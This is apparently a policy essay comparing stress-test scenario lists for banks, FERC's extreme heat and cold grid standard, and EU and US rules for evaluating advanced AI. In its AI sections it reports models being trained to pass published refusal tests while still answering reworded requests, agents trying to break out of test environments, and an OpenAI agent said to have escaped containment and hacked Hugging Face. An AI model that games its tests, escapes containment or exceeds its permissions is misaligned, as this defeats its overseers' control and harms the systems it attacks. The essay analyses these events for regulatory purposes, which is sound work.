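# Choosing mandatory stress-test scenarios when future hazards are unknown, with application to AI evaluation

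## What a mandatory scenario list is and what it can miss

A mandatory scenario list is a set of emergencies, some historical and some invented, that a regulator requires organisations to study before they face anything similar. Banks work out how much they would lose in a specified recession. Electricity grid planners work out whether they could keep supplying power through a specified cold spell. Developers of advanced AI models test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or whether it oversteps its instructions, and governments have begun to require some of these tests by law. The regulator has to choose the scenarios in advance, so the list may not include the next disaster.

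### The basic terms

In UNDRR's *Hazard*, an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, a hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The hazard is only one part of the risk. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, an explainer from the same office, gives the relation as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

The same frost does little harm where few people live, or where the power stations can run in the cold.

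A scenario is one specified instance of a hazard, detailed enough to simulate or run as a test. For extreme cold, a scenario could be five days at −15 °C across three states, with a stated power demand and number of frozen gas plants. Because the scenario fixes the hazard and the exposure, the result shows how vulnerable the organisation is.

Regulators want stress-test scenarios to be both severe, meaning far from ordinary conditions, and plausible, meaning they could really happen. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, describes a stress test in its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) as an evaluation of a bank's finances under a "severe but plausible" scenario, and its *Stress testing* (2026) keeps the phrase. Plausibility is more open to judgment than severity. The Committee found that before the 2008 financial crisis, boards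 and senior managers often dismissed extreme scenarios as implausible.

AI developers call a test of a model an evaluation, and the full set of tests they run on it an evaluation suite. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, caution that most evaluations measure what a model can do. Risk also depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The invented examples below show how the terms carry over from one field to another.

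| Term | Grid | Banking | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Extreme cold | A run on deposits | An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) acting outside its instructions |
| Scenario | Five days at −15 °C across three states | Depositors withdraw a fifth of their money in two days | An agent repairing a database comes across a password that its user never gave it |
| Severity | How cold, how widespread and how long | How much money leaves, and how fast | How much the agent could reach with the password |
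| Plausibility | Whether the region's weather could turn that cold | Whether depositors could move so much so quickly | Whether users really give agents such tasks and such access |
| Mandatory list | The heat and cold events that every planner in a zone must study | The recessions in a supervisor's annual test | The tests that a rule obliges a developer to run |
| Collection of tests | A planner's set of grid studies | A bank's stress-testing programme | An evaluation suite |

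### Why regulators prescribe scenarios

Organisations that choose their own tests tend to choose easy ones. In *Why banks failed the stress test*, Haldane (2009), who was responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, recalled a seminar the Bank held with commercial banks some years before the crisis. Officials asked the banks why the stress tests they routinely ran were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe test, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

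A single remark at one meeting is weak evidence, but the Basel Committee's review of the crisis is consistent with it. The scenarios that banks had labelled "severe" typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings, and risk managers at many banks struggled to persuade senior managers to accept harsher ones. An AI developer that picks the tests for a model it hopes to release next month has a similar motive to keep them mild.

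Prescribed scenarios also allow comparison. If one bank tests itself against a 2 per cent fall in national output and another against a 5 per cent fall, the results don't show which bank is stronger. Shared scenarios also matter on the grid, because a utility may plan to import electricity from its neighbour during a cold spell, and the plan fails if the same cold has left the neighbour short of power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2023), which ordered a new American planning standard for extreme heat and cold, therefore calls for all planners likely to face the same weather to use consistent benchmark events (defined spells of extreme weather).

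AI evaluation results are especially hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompt wording or test set-up can change a model's score, and that developers judge their models against different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. A common scenario list would help only if it also specified the prompt wording, test set-up and baseline.

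A mandatory list is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a planner studied a defined event but can hardly check whether a planner studied enough. The earlier American grid standard gave examples of extreme events and added a catch-all requiring planners to study other events that their operating experience suggested might disturb a wide area. It did not specifically require anyone to study extreme heat or cold. Yet the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission counted at least seven major spells of heat or cold since 2011, each of which led operators to cut off some customers. The commission concluded that without specific requirements a new standard might improve little on the old one, and it wanted a common framework partly to make auditing easier.

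Having the authorities prescribe scenarios does not remove the problem of motive, however. Haldane thought the authorities were better placed than banks to design a severe scenario because they ought to suffer less from "disaster myopia", the tendency to treat a rare event as less likely the longer ago it last happened, until people act as if it could not happen at all. In the same speech he admitted that officials are just as prone to it, and that the tests they had required before the crisis relied too heavily on a decade of unusual calm.

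David Aikman, a former Bank of England economist, makes the related complaint in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that the authority running a stress test often also supervises the banks, so a bad result reflects on its own work. He does not accuse anyone of rigging the results, but he points out that the International Monetary Fund, which supervises no banks, reached a gloomier result in October 2020. Under the Fund's scenario, core capital at about 30 per cent of the world's most important banks would fall below 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. The comparison is loose, since the Fund used its own scenario and its own set of banks. Even so, comparability and enforcement are safer grounds for prescribing scenarios than any superior foresight among regulators.

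### Four ways a list can fail

Organisations can follow a list exactly and still be unprepared for a disaster. The hazard that strikes may be absent from the list, or listed in too mild a form. Two listed hazards may strike together. Or the organisations may have prepared only for the listed case.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is the usual example of a hazard missing from the list. It held long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose steeply in 2022, and depositors, alarmed by the bank's losses, rushed to withdraw their money. CU Times (2023) reported that the Federal Reserve's scenarios, with exceptions in 2013 and 2015, had almost exclusively modelled recessions in which short-term rates fall. The example is imperfect, though, because the Federal Reserve had never tested this bank. Fortune (2023) explained that a bank enters the programme only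 once its assets have averaged at least $100 billion over four quarters, and that two to three years of practice runs follow. Silicon Valley Bank reached that average at the end of 2021. Supervisors would therefore have learned nothing directly about it from a rising-rate scenario in the 2022 test, although they would have learned something about other banks.

A list can include a hazard but set it at too mild a level. Before the financial crisis, British rules required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years stress. A bank could meet that requirement with either a mild or a severe scenario because, as Haldane showed, the severity depended heavily on which years were counted. Over the 25 years to 2007, the worst annual change in British output was −1.4 per cent. Over records that begin in 1857, the average once-in-25-years figure is −3.8 per cent, nearly three times as deep.

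A scenario can also combine a severe headline shock with mild assumptions about everything else. The Bank of England's 2021 test assumed a fall in world output about seven standard deviations below the historical average, and no major bank fell below its required minimum. Aikman, in the Systemic Risk Centre essay, finds this result hard to believe. He argues that modellers in such exercises generally assume that funding markets keep working, that no large foreign bank collapses in disorder, and that banks know from the start when the downturn will end. A measure based on share prices put the British banks' capital shortfall at £50–60 billion after a much simpler shock, a 20 per cent fall in world share prices. He grants that such measures are imperfect, and banks may simply have become stronger. But anyone judging a scenario's severity has to examine all its assumptions, including those about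 conditions that were not stressed.

A list that tests each hazard separately can miss the combined effect of two hazards on it. Suppose a grid has 5 gigawatts of spare capacity in summer. A heat wave uses up 3 gigawatts as people turn on their air conditioners, and a drought removes another 3 as the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams run low. The grid passes both tests but fails in a hot, dry summer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cites the American weather agency's finding that climate change is making such compound events more common. Banks also neglected combinations. Haldane mentions a 2005 survey in which only a small minority of firms had considered several shocks at once. A regulator cannot simply add every combination, because ten hazards already form 45 pairs and 120 triples.

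Preparation for only the listed case is harder for outsiders to detect, because the results look good. During the crisis, British officials asked banks to run a common scenario much like the events then unfolding. Some banks replied that a new test would take months, because they ran such exercises only once a year as part of their regulatory preparations. Haldane concluded that banks had used stress testing to manage regulation, not risk. The Basel Committee accordingly tells banks in its current guideline not to limit their own tests to the scenarios supervisors prescribe.

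An AI developer can unintentionally fall into the same habit by training a model until it refuses every request in a published test but still answers the same requests when they are reworded. High scores on published tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said that his firm's agents surpassed every public test of hacking skill within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. He added that the field was still far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater sells a rival form of testing, so his claims call for some caution, but he is right to distinguish test scores from the ability to do harm in a real environment.

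### Three degrees of ignorance

How far a regulator can guard against these failures depends on what anyone knows about the hazard.

Some hazards have a known frequency. Weather records in many places are long enough for a planner to estimate the temperature that a city reaches once in 50 years, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission suggested defining benchmark events this way. A list suits such hazards well because the regulator can pick a frequency and use the record to estimate the severity. But these estimates become outdated. Panellists at a 2021 conference held by the commission agreed that climate change had made past weather a poor guide to future conditions.

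Other hazards are familiar but have no reliable frequency. Bankers know what a run is but cannot say how often a run of a given size and speed will hit a given bank. Economists call this uncertainty "Knightian", after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk with known odds. AI agents overstepping their instructions are another such hazard, though cases have begun to accumulate (Slater described models trying to break out of the isolated environments in which his firm tests them). Counting incidents does not yet give a rate. Ziosi and colleagues note that many public databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attract the most attention over the most probable or severe. A list can include such a hazard, but the regulator has to set its severity by judgement and should say so.

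People may assign a probability to a hazard even when they don't know the odds. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Haldane pointed out that if daily losses followed a bell curve, a loss of even 7.26 standard deviations would occur about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. The model was wrong, but its users had thought they knew the odds.

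Finally, no list can contain a hazard that nobody has described, though a list may still help indirectly. The capital that a bank holds against a listed recession will also absorb losses from an unforeseen cause, and a power station built for cold spells can run in other shortages. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve (2023) similarly called for broad resilience across the financial system, rather than a focus only on "specific risk drivers", and for several scenarios in each stress test.

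It is less clear how far such help carries over to AI. Limiting the systems that an agent can reach protects against many kinds of misbehaviour, including some that nobody has thought of, but training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents has no obvious effect on what it will do with a password it happens to find. A long list of AI scenarios can even do harm if people assume it is complete, and Ziosi and colleagues relay a similar warning about catalogues of AI risks.

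A regulator drawing up a list therefore has several decisions to make, in roughly this order. The first is which hazards to require. The regulator can start with a few, as the American grid rule of 2023 did with heat and cold, or name a wider set, as the European Union does for AI. The second is whether to give every organisation the same scenarios or fit them to each one's footprint, meaning the area, activities or uses for which it is answerable. The regulator must then set a severity for each event, taking it from the record where a good one exists and constructing it where one does not. Someone also has to keep searching for hazards that the list leaves out, and the list needs a date for revision. In AI that date may have to come soon. Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*, quoted by Axios, found that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

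## Requiring hazards in phases or all at once

A regulator that knows of several serious hazards can require organisations to study them all at once, or it can start with the worst and add the rest later. A short first list is more manageable for engineers, who have limited time. But the hazards left off may go unstudied for years, and some of them do the most harm in combination. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) heard both arguments before it issued Order No. 896, its June 2023 rule on extreme heat and cold.

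### The dispute over drought, wind and smoke

FERC directs the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which it has certified for this purpose, to draft the grid's technical standards, and then decides whether to approve them. In 2022 FERC proposed ordering a standard on extreme heat and cold. It also asked whether the standard should cover drought, and whether planners could model other extreme events in future. FERC was concerned that long droughts, particularly in hot weather, could reduce the output of power stations and contribute to transmission outages over a wide area.

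Most respondents to the question about drought wanted it included. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, pointed out that drought affects hydroelectric stations as well as fossil-fuel and nuclear stations that use water for cooling. Drought tends to come with high temperatures and wildfires, so a heat study that left it out would overestimate the available electricity. NERC agreed that planners in drought-prone areas should study it. The American Clean Power Association, which represents renewable energy companies, wanted every region to do so, because droughts were already widespread and climate change would make them more frequent. Its members had something to gain, since wind and solar farms need little water and would do well in such a study, but leaving drought out would still overestimate supply.

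A group of electricity trade associations also supported studying drought wherever it had been a problem or plausibly could become one. But they asked FERC for a phased approach rather than one standard covering every kind of extreme weather. They also thought drought might need a different method, such as treating it as a fuel shortage, because it lasts much longer than a heat wave.

Several respondents wanted a much longer list. NERC proposed high winds, weak winds, dust, smoke, fog and heavy cloud. Its answer deserves some weight because a longer list meant more work for its own staff, who would have to draft the standard. Others added wildfires, hurricanes, tornadoes and ice storms, and the utility Southern California Edison mentioned landslides on burnt hillsides and rain falling on snow, which can send water over the top of a dam. The Electric Power Research Institute suggested fitting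 the hazards to each planning area.

On the other side, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, and LCRA, a Texas utility, wanted to require only heat and cold. MISO argued that extreme temperatures raise demand for electricity and keep it high, whereas a hurricane or tornado may cut customers off and so reduce demand. It added that grid operators would keep preparing for storms in their daily work. LCRA said the existing planning standard dealt with drought and the other events. Tri-State, a power supplier, said forecasts of generating capacity already accounted for drought.

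FERC ordered a standard covering only heat and cold. It declined to require a specific assessment of drought and said it was "not persuaded" that a directive on the other events was "warranted at this time".

### How well FERC's reasons hold up

FERC's main argument about drought was that planners would study it anyway. Any drought that accompanied a past heat wave would be in the weather data behind the planning case (the model of the grid under a benchmark event). Planners could examine a worse drought in a sensitivity case, which reruns the planning case with one or more assumptions changed.

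The standard NERC then wrote guarantees neither. According to NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024), a heat wave or cold spell qualifies as a benchmark event on its three-day average temperature alone. That average does not measure reservoir levels, so planners could pick a heat wave from a wet year. Planners must adjust demand, generation and transmission for season and temperature. They may also use other data, including low reservoir levels, but the document describes no requirement to do so and never mentions drought.

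The sensitivity case is a weak safeguard too. Planners must vary at least one of generation, demand or the power moving between regions. A planner can meet the requirement by raising demand, without considering water. Lowering generation would capture part of a drought's effect, but not the transmission outages that FERC itself had linked to drought.

FERC had criticised sensitivity cases elsewhere in the same order. LCRA and New York's grid operator had argued that planners already studied heat and cold through such cases, and FERC replied that changing a single variable cannot represent the many simultaneous failures that extreme weather causes. The criticism is weaker for drought, because the planner would start from a case that already included the heat and could reduce the output of many stations together. Still, it is awkward for FERC to rely for drought on a method it had just found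 inadequate for heat.

Planners also have a weaker duty to act on a drought studied this way. *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025), a presentation by an engineer at the Texas grid operator ERCOT, explains that planners must draw up a plan to correct the problem if the modelled grid fails in the main planning case, either with no further equipment lost or after the loss of one more component. If it fails in a sensitivity case, such as one with a severe drought, they need only identify possible actions and are not required to strengthen the grid.

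FERC also relied on forecasts of generating capacity, as Tri-State had suggested. These forecasts show whether a region will have enough electricity. But FERC explained elsewhere in the order that the new standard was about whether the transmission system could deliver electricity, and was not meant to duplicate the work on supply. In a drought, a neighbouring region may have spare power that the lines between the two can't carry.

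FERC's argument about geography is sound for some of the omitted events. FERC observed that heat and cold usually affect large areas, whereas tornadoes, floods and wildfires have more local effects. The new standard requires neighbouring planners to work together across wide zones, which a tornado rarely calls for. But NERC had described the conditions on its own list as widespread and long-lasting, and the argument does not rebut that. The argument is weakest for a lull in the wind during extreme temperatures, which the Electric Power Research Institute had suggested studying. Such a lull can cover a large area, and in a cold spell it removes supply just as demand peaks, so it resembles heat and cold on both points that FERC considered decisive.

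The best reason for leaving out hurricanes and tornadoes is that they affect demand differently from heat waves. A planning case for a heat wave tests whether the grid can serve more demand than usual. After a hurricane, many customers have no working connection, and the main task is repair. It would be hard to represent both in one model, which is why FERC doubted that this standard was the right place to cover storms. That is a reason to write a separate standard for storms, but it doesn't apply to drought, smoke or still air, because customers stay connected and still want power.

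LCRA was partly right that the omitted events already had a place in the rules. As Kang notes, the older planning standard, TPL-001-5.1, includes wildfires, hurricanes and tornadoes among its "extreme events". But it requires planners only to evaluate possible actions, and FERC pointed out that they need no corrective plan even if a study shows cascading outages, in which one failure sets off another across a wide area. *FERC Takes Crucial Steps toward Better Grid Reliability*, the Environmental Defense Fund's response to the new rule, called the earlier requirements "only limited evaluation". From April 2030 the new standard will require planners to draw up plans to fix certain weaknesses that heat and cold expose, whereas the older standard requires much less of them for storms and fires.

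The words "at this time" left FERC free to add hazards later, but FERC set no date for doing so and did not say which hazard it would consider next. The trade associations had asked for a list in phases, and FERC adopted a first phase without committing to a second.

### Phased compliance is a different matter

A phased list adds hazards over time, while phased compliance keeps the hazards the same and brings the duties attached to them into effect in stages. Officials describe both as gradual, so they are easy to confuse. A regulator could require ten hazards from the start and give everyone five years to comply, or require a single hazard with immediate effect.

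FERC was far stricter about the timetable than about the list. It let NERC stagger the duties, provided that the first began within 12 months of approval and that NERC set a clear deadline for all of them. PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic states, had said that a year was too short to turn a new standard into working methods, and the utility American Electric Power had wanted at least two years for one type of analysis. The stages also follow the order of the work, because nobody can test a planning case before building it. An earlier NERC standard, on the electrical disturbances that solar storms cause, took effect over four years for similar reasons.

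The new standard, TPL-008-1, won approval from FERC (2025) on 20 February 2025, after a consultation that drew no comments or protests. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) and Kang's presentation give this timetable:

| Date | What planners must do |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Agree who is responsible for each part of the work |
| 1 April 2028 | Choose the heat and cold events, build the planning and sensitivity cases, and set criteria for judging the results |
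| 1 April 2030 | Finish the first full assessment, draw up any corrective plans and share results on request |

The first stage began on time. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, listed TPL-008-1 in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) among the standards taking effect on 1 April 2026. By late 2026, American planners were required to have divided up the work, but not yet to have chosen a heat wave or cold spell to study. Ontario's dates are three months later, according to IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for TPL-008-1*. Some planners will finish early, as FERC strongly encouraged. ERCOT plans to complete its first study by December 2029.

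NERC's first draft, in July 2024, allowed 36 and 60 months for the second and third stages, and NERC later cut a year from each. Even so, the first assessments are due almost seven years after FERC's order. If FERC waited for those assessments before ordering a standard on another hazard, and the second standard took as long as the first, planners would finish studying that hazard in about 2037.

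### What has followed since 2023

TPL-008-1 took effect covering only extreme temperatures. When FERC approved the standard, it said it expected NERC to add projections of future weather to its library of benchmark events. Those projections would give planners better information about heat and cold but would not add a new hazard.

Another standard may indirectly fill part of this gap. Utility Dive reported in December 2024 that NERC's board had adopted BAL-007-1 on the same day as TPL-008-1. It requires the organisations that balance supply and demand to assess whether they could run short of energy in the near term, considering fuel supplies and the limits of their power stations. A drought or a lull in the wind would appear in such an assessment as lost supply, if forecasters predicted it. But a near-term assessment comes too late to justify a new transmission line, for which planners need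 studies that look six to ten years ahead.

Alongside Order No. 896, FERC also issued Order No. 897, *One-Time Informational Reports on Extreme Weather Vulnerability Assessments* (2023), which required every transmission provider to describe how it assessed its own exposure to extreme weather. In response to *Appendix A* to that order, providers had to state whether they carried out such assessments, how often, and for which types of event. Their answers might have helped FERC choose the next hazard. FERC gave NERC an extra six months to draft the heat and cold standard so that the drafters could use the answers.

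The reports arrived on schedule. NYISO's *One-Time Informational Report* (2023), a joint filing by New York's grid operator and the state's transmission companies, and the joint report from PJM (2023) and its members are both dated 25 October 2023. Their influence on the standard is hard to detect. When NERC explained how it had met each of FERC's directives, it cited weather data, outside experts and the comments on Order No. 896, but not these reports.

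The design of the exercise limited its value in any case. At the proposal stage FERC said it wanted to gather information without setting new requirements, and it did not ask for the results of anyone's assessment, so the answers could show which hazards each company looked at but not which would do the most damage. James Danly, one of the commissioners, voted for the order but complained in *Commissioner James Danly Statement* that FERC should explain why it wanted the data "or not collect it at all". His criticism seems fair. If FERC had announced that it would use the reports to pick the next hazard, companies would have known what to include, and the phased list would have had a second step.

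### When phasing costs less

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that three hazards cost the public $60 million, $30 million and $10 million a year, and that each loss stops once planners finish studying that hazard. Each study would take the planners a year if they worked on nothing else.

If they take the hazards one at a time, largest first, the public loses 100 in the first year, 40 in the second and 10 in the third, or 150 in all. If they work on all three at once and finish them all at the end of the third year, the public loses 100 each year, or 300 in all. Even in the worst order, smallest to largest, the public loses 250. As long as the hazards are separate, finishing work on one of them early reduces the total loss.

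When studies differ in length, however, planners should rank hazards by annual loss divided by years of study, so the largest hazard does not always come first. If the hazard with an annual loss of 60 needed three years of study, it would score 20, while the hazard with an annual loss of 30 would score 30 if it needed one year. The total loss would then be 320 if planners started with the smaller of these two hazards and 350 if they started with the larger.

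Hazards that strike together change the result. Add a loss of 40 a year that arises only from a combination, such as a heat wave after a long drought. Separate studies never catch it. A combined study does, and stops the loss at the end of the third year. Over ten years the totals are:

| Loss over ten years | One at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate hazards | 150 | 300 |
| Joint hazard, at 40 a year | 400 | 120 |
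| Total | 550 | 420 |

To find the break-even point, write *j* for the annual cost of the joint hazard. The two approaches cost the same when

150 + 10*j* = 300 + 3*j*,

so *j* = 150 ÷ 7, or about 21 a year. Below that figure phasing is cheaper, and above it the combined study is. The threshold is fairly low, at roughly a fifth of what the three separate hazards cost. It also depends on how far ahead the regulator looks. Over five years the break-even is 75 a year, and over twenty it is about 9, because a combination that nobody studies goes on causing losses. Delays in repair push the threshold the other way. If planners needed two more years after each study to fix what they had found, the ten-year break-even would rise to 30.

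A third approach, not in the table, does better than either. The planners could study the hazards one at a time and then spend a fourth year on the combination, for a total of 150 + 4 × 40 = 310. This holds only if the joint study happens. On these figures, it must finish within six years and nine months, or studying everything together from the start would have been better. The first round of heat and cold studies will have taken almost that long.

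Requiring every hazard at once does not guarantee a combined study, either. If planners complete three separate studies by the same deadline and never model two hazards together, they lose 300 on the separate hazards and 400 on the joint one, for the worst total of all, 700. Southern California Edison had suggested to FERC that NERC consider requiring tests of events that strike the same region together or in quick succession.

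Nobody has published real values for these quantities, so the calculation cannot prove that FERC chose wrongly. FERC estimated that the paperwork for TPL-008-1 would take about 16,900 hours a year across 266 planning organisations. That figure covers review and record-keeping, so it is little help in judging the resources needed to model another hazard. The trade associations did warn that the new models would take extra time, expertise and software.

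FERC could reasonably leave tornadoes for a later phase, because they are local, need a different kind of model and have little to do with heat. Drought was a poor choice to postpone, because it often coincides with heat, and planners already building a hot-weather case could represent much of its effect by lowering the output of stations that depend on water. FERC could have followed NERC's suggestion and required a combined heat and drought case only in drought-prone areas, which would have added little work elsewhere.

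The calculation assumes that losses mount while the studies are under way, as they do for a power grid, which has to keep running while its planners work. An AI developer can hold back a new model until the tests are complete, so testing for everything together delays the release but doesn't expose the public in the meantime. The argument for phasing is therefore weaker for tests before release than it is for the grid, though it becomes strong again once a model is in use. Combinations of hazards also matter for AI. A model that can break into computer systems when asked, and that sometimes exceeds its instructions, could do harm that neither a hacking test nor an obedience test would reveal by itself.

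## The risks that AI rules name and those they leave open

FERC required planners to study two hazards and set no date for adding others. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for advanced AI models names four risks that developers must always assess, and it goes further than FERC by also making each developer look for other risks its own model might pose. California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophe by its consequences, such as the death toll or the cost of the damage, and let developers decide which tests would show that a model could cause one.

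### What the AI Act itself requires

The duty to evaluate comes from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. As set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the article requires a developer to evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce any systemic risks the model could pose in the EU.

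The duty covers only the most advanced models. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the current threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the calculations a computer performs while training the model. The threshold measures the scale of training, not danger, so the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. It can do so in response to an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

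Article 55 does not name any hazards. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer could not easily tell from this definition alone whether to test for help with bioweapons, emotional dependence on a chatbot, or both.

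The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the Commission released in July 2025, sets out in more detail how a developer can meet its safety and security duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, while Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

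Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, which is less legal protection than CSET described. CSET wrote that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply. But the Act, as reproduced in *Article 55*, attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate, so Meta still has to assess its models' risks.

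### Four hazards without set scenarios

Signatories must assess these four risks for every model that the Code covers, even if they think a particular model is harmless:

| Named risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model reliably |
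| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios in which the harm might occur and tests the model's relevant abilities and tendencies. It then works out how the harm could unfold and estimates its probability and severity. It defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Finally, it decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later improvements in the model. If it is not, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead.

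In the terms used for the grid, the Code names hazards but sets no benchmark events. Developers write their own scenarios, in an "appropriate" number and at an appropriate level of detail. One company could test whether its model helps a trained chemist make a known nerve agent, while another tests whether its model helps a beginner. Both would have assessed the chemical risk, but their results would not show which model was more dangerous. CSET also points out that developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The Code therefore ensures that every signatory considers the same four risks, but the results are much less comparable than those of bank tests, which use common scenarios.

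The four risks can also occur together. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack required both skill at hacking and a tendency to go beyond the limits of a test. The Code recognises that one risk can trigger another, and it requires developers to judge the overall risk as well as each one separately, but it does not require any scenario that combines two of the named risks.

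### How a developer looks for a fifth risk

A separate procedure is meant to find risks beyond the four. The developer first lists candidate risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The developer must also consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for these models) and the Scientific Panel.

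The developer next analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. A systemic risk must be specific to highly advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model. Other characteristics add to the concern, such as harm that develops quickly or is hard to reverse. The Code's list of possible sources of risk contains 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors, such as the number of users and the tools that a model can operate. The developer then decides which candidates count as systemic risks and assesses those along with the named four.

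The developer should have no trouble putting emotional dependence on its list, because public mental health is among the Code's examples and people can come to rely on a chatbot in ways that damage their mental health. The sources of this risk are also easy to identify. The model may be persuasive, and it may have hundreds of millions of users, enough that the impact could be significant and widespread.

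The difficulty is that the risk must be specific to highly advanced capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. One developer could argue that much weaker chatbots also make people dependent, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. Another could argue that a more persuasive model creates a different and larger risk. The definition allows both readings, but a developer who adopts the first never has to write a scenario for the risk. The first argument could also exclude discrimination or false information, but not any of the four named risks, which developers must assess in any case.

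A risk that remains after this step may also be judged by looser criteria. Developers must define measurable tiers for the four named risks, but for an added risk they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This is reasonable, since it is hard to say what level of capability would make a chatbot harmful to mental health. However, it gives developers more freedom to decide that the risk is acceptable.

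The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but it makes this part of the study of each risk already identified. Testers studying cyberattacks may find a new kind of attack, but they are less likely to find a hazard unrelated to computers, so the requirement cannot fully replace a broader search.

### What enforcement has reached

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also withdraw or even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

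The Commission began with formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data.

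On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment and any resulting changes to the companies' risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

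How far the Act applies to these incidents is in dispute. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the rules do not apply to a model in testing unless it escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, the Commission could act only after containment had failed. The Code is stricter on this point, because signatories commit to assessing risks throughout development as well as after release.

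The published accounts of these requests mention no challenge to a developer's list of further risks. The Commission has focused mainly on loss of control and hacking, understandably after a summer of break-ins. Virkkunen said the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The AI Office also has limited staff. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety.

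The named risks have also shaped the work of the Scientific Panel. At its November meeting, the panel discussed evaluations; cyber risk; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". This list covers all four named risks and adds one broad category, socio-technical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use a technology. The panel can consider other risks under that category, but most of the risks that developers must find for themselves would have to fit within it.

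### American laws that define the outcome

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law does not require any particular test.

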